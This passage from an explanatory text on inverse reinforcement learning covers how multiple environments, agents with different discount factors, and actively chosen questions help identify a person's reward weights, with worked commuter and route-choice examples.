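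Amin and Singh consider such control over the environment unrealistic, so they also tried a version in which the experimenter can only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. A greedy program chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, assuming the agent would give the least informative response. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any cell averaged 0.27, against 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The error from any single maze was above 5. The random methods did worse partly because they stopped improving, probably when typical mazes could provide no more information.

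*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes generalising to new tasks as its main contribution, in contrast to earlier methods that used several environments only to imitate the agent's behaviour there.

### Two agents with different horizons

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that two agents can be enough if they share a reward function but discount the future differently. The driver's commute illustrates why. Potential shaping with a potential of 4 at the junction didn't change how often the driver took the highway. Add an impatient driver with the same rewards who counts the second stretch of road at half its value:

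| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to junction | −3.0 | +1.0 |
| Junction to office | −2.4 | −6.4 |
| City centre | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Patient driver takes the highway | 55% | 55% |
| Impatient driver takes the highway | 80% | 97% |

The patient driver's choices show that the highway is better by 0.2 in total. The impatient driver's choices show that it is better by 1.4 when the second stretch counts half. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives −1.2 for half the second stretch, so the whole stretch is worth −2.4, which rules out the shaped reward.

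The reward in this example is still not fully determined, because adding the same amount to both ways of leaving home changes nobody's choice. Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, the policies of two agents, or of one agent in two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the two situations are "value-distinguishing". They also assume that the agents are noisy in a known way and that the learner knows their policies and the effects of every action.

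That condition is hard to check as stated. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For each action, write down two tables of numbers side by side, one per agent, each containing

I − γ × T

where T holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state and I is the identity matrix. Stack these for all actions. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. A researcher can work this out before collecting any behaviour, since it uses only the road map and the discount factors.

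The test is simpler when two agents share an environment and differ only in their discount factors. It subtracts one action's movement probabilities from those of each other action, and the resulting matrix must have rank n − 1, where n is the number of states. The commute has three states, so the matrix needs rank 2, but there is only one real decision, so its rank is 1. The rank would be 2 if the driver could also turn round at the junction and go home.

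Knowing the features makes the reward easier to identify. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the value-weights model, Rolland and colleagues give a similar condition, which is easier to satisfy when there are fewer features. If no combination of the features gives the same reward everywhere, the weights can be recovered exactly, without the leftover constant.

Rolland and colleagues prove that observing any number of agents cannot fully identify the reward if the state includes something that changes independently of the agents' actions, such as the weather. A commuter may love rainy days, but if it rains regardless of what she does, her love of rain never affects her route. This gap is harmless unless she gains some influence over whether she travels in the rain, for example by choosing which day to travel.

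The larger problem in practice is precision. If the less patient driver had a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.5, the learner would have to divide the difference between the drivers by 0.05, so an error of 0.01 in that difference would become an error of 0.2 in the reward. Cao and colleagues warn about this instability, and Rolland and colleagues add that small errors in the movement probabilities can make the rank test misleading. The learner also needs the right discount factors. If it assumed 0.6 for the less patient driver, it would put the second stretch at −3.0. Finally, the method assumes that two people have identical rewards and differ only in patience, which is a strong assumption for two commuters. Observing one person before and after a road closure seems safer.

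### Trips on which time and fuel diverge

In the simulated Shanghai network, routes that save time usually save fuel. The worst-recovered driver there had weights of 0 on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency, but the learner estimated them as 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. A better test needs trips on which these two sets of weights lead to different choices.

In an invented example, slow streets take 3 minutes and 1.5 units of fuel per kilometre, and a fast road takes 1 minute and 1 unit. The direct route is 2 km of slow streets, which takes 6 minutes and 3 units of fuel. The alternative is an equally comfortable detour on the fast road.

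| Length of detour | Time and fuel | Choice with true weights | Choice with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 km | 2.5 and 2.5 | detour | detour |
| 4 km | 4 and 4 | detour | detour |
| 5.5 km | 5.5 and 5.5 | detour | slow streets |
| 7 km | 7 and 7 | slow streets | slow streets |

Only detours between about 5.25 and 6 km distinguish the two rival models. Time and fuel also conflict at 4 km, but the models predict the same choice there. The conflict has to be close to the point where the models' predictions switch, and everyday trips seldom fall in such a narrow range.

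The two sets of weights produced the same routes throughout the Shanghai test, so an experimenter trying to tell them apart would have to change the destination, close a road, or ask about trips that nobody in the data takes. Asking only about pairs that the two models rank differently would take about 400 answers, instead of the 8,000 random choices estimated earlier.

### Letting a program choose the questions

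Active learners, programs that choose their own questions, usually keep many candidate sets of weights and favour the question expected to rule out or cast doubt on the most candidates. Brown and colleagues describe two common rules for choosing a question, which are to remove as much as possible of the remaining space of weights or to maximise the expected information in the answer. When respondents are noisy, the information rule accounts for some answers being nearly random.

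Suppose two candidates have efficiency weights of 0.63 and 0.68, the driver has β = 3, and both candidates are equally likely before the question is asked. One bit of information would be enough to tell which candidate is correct.

| Question | Chance of yes at 0.63 | Chance of yes at 0.68 | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical routes | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Gain 2 units of sustainability for nothing | 90% | 87% | 0.002 |
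| Give up 0.35 for 0.65 | 51% | 48% | 0.001 |
| Give up 3.5 for 6.5 | 65% | 29% | 0.09 |

A yes to the small trade moves the odds between the candidates from even to about 52 to 48, so a learner that allows for noise won't discard half the range because of one mistaken answer, as the search at the start did. The large trade is about 90 times as informative. Both trades have the ideal break-even point, so the difference comes entirely from the size of the stakes.

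The source of the trajectories in the questions also matters. In the firefighter simulation, learners that asked about trajectories from their own partly trained policies did far better than one limited to recorded comparisons, though they used far more answers than real firefighters could give. In the driving simulator, Brown and colleagues found that test questions generated at random from the estimated reward performed badly. Most compared two poor trajectories, and the tests became so strict that almost no candidate passed.

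### Tired people, odd options and changing contexts

Suppose a person answers carelessly 10% of the time, however easy the question. They will then answer three questions in a row correctly only 73% of the time, so more than a quarter of the searches would end in the wrong range. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error per question to about 3%, but requires nine questions. If nine questions tire the person enough to raise the error rate to 20%, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time, the same as the original error rate. A fixed list of questions has the advantage that careless answers tend to show up as contradictions, whereas an adaptive search can skip the questions that would have exposed them.

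The most informative questions also tend to be the strangest. A driver asked whether to give up 3.5 units of efficiency for 6.5 of sustainability has to compare trips several times longer than their commute, and gambles between the best and worst places on a map are even stranger. People may guess at the answers or misjudge the probabilities, so a question about a plausible road closure may well be more informative in practice, even though it is less informative in theory.

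Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose a model in which the grounding stays fixed but the weights depend on context, such as whether a trip is for business or leisure. For example, a driver's efficiency weight might be 0.75 on workdays and 0.55 at weekends. On Monday she would refuse to give up 0.35 of efficiency for 0.65 of the other value, but on Saturday she would accept. A learner with a single pair of weights would treat the difference as noise. Asking the same question several times in each context would reveal the pattern, but it multiplies the number of questions by the number of contexts.

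Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest keeping that number small, for example by grouping similar contexts, because a person's values shouldn't change between 9:00 and 9:01. They have not yet tested their proposed architecture. Context also undermines the method of changing the roads, which assumes that the reward stays the same when the surroundings change. A road closure that sends the driver through a crowded neighbourhood may change her weights as well as her route.
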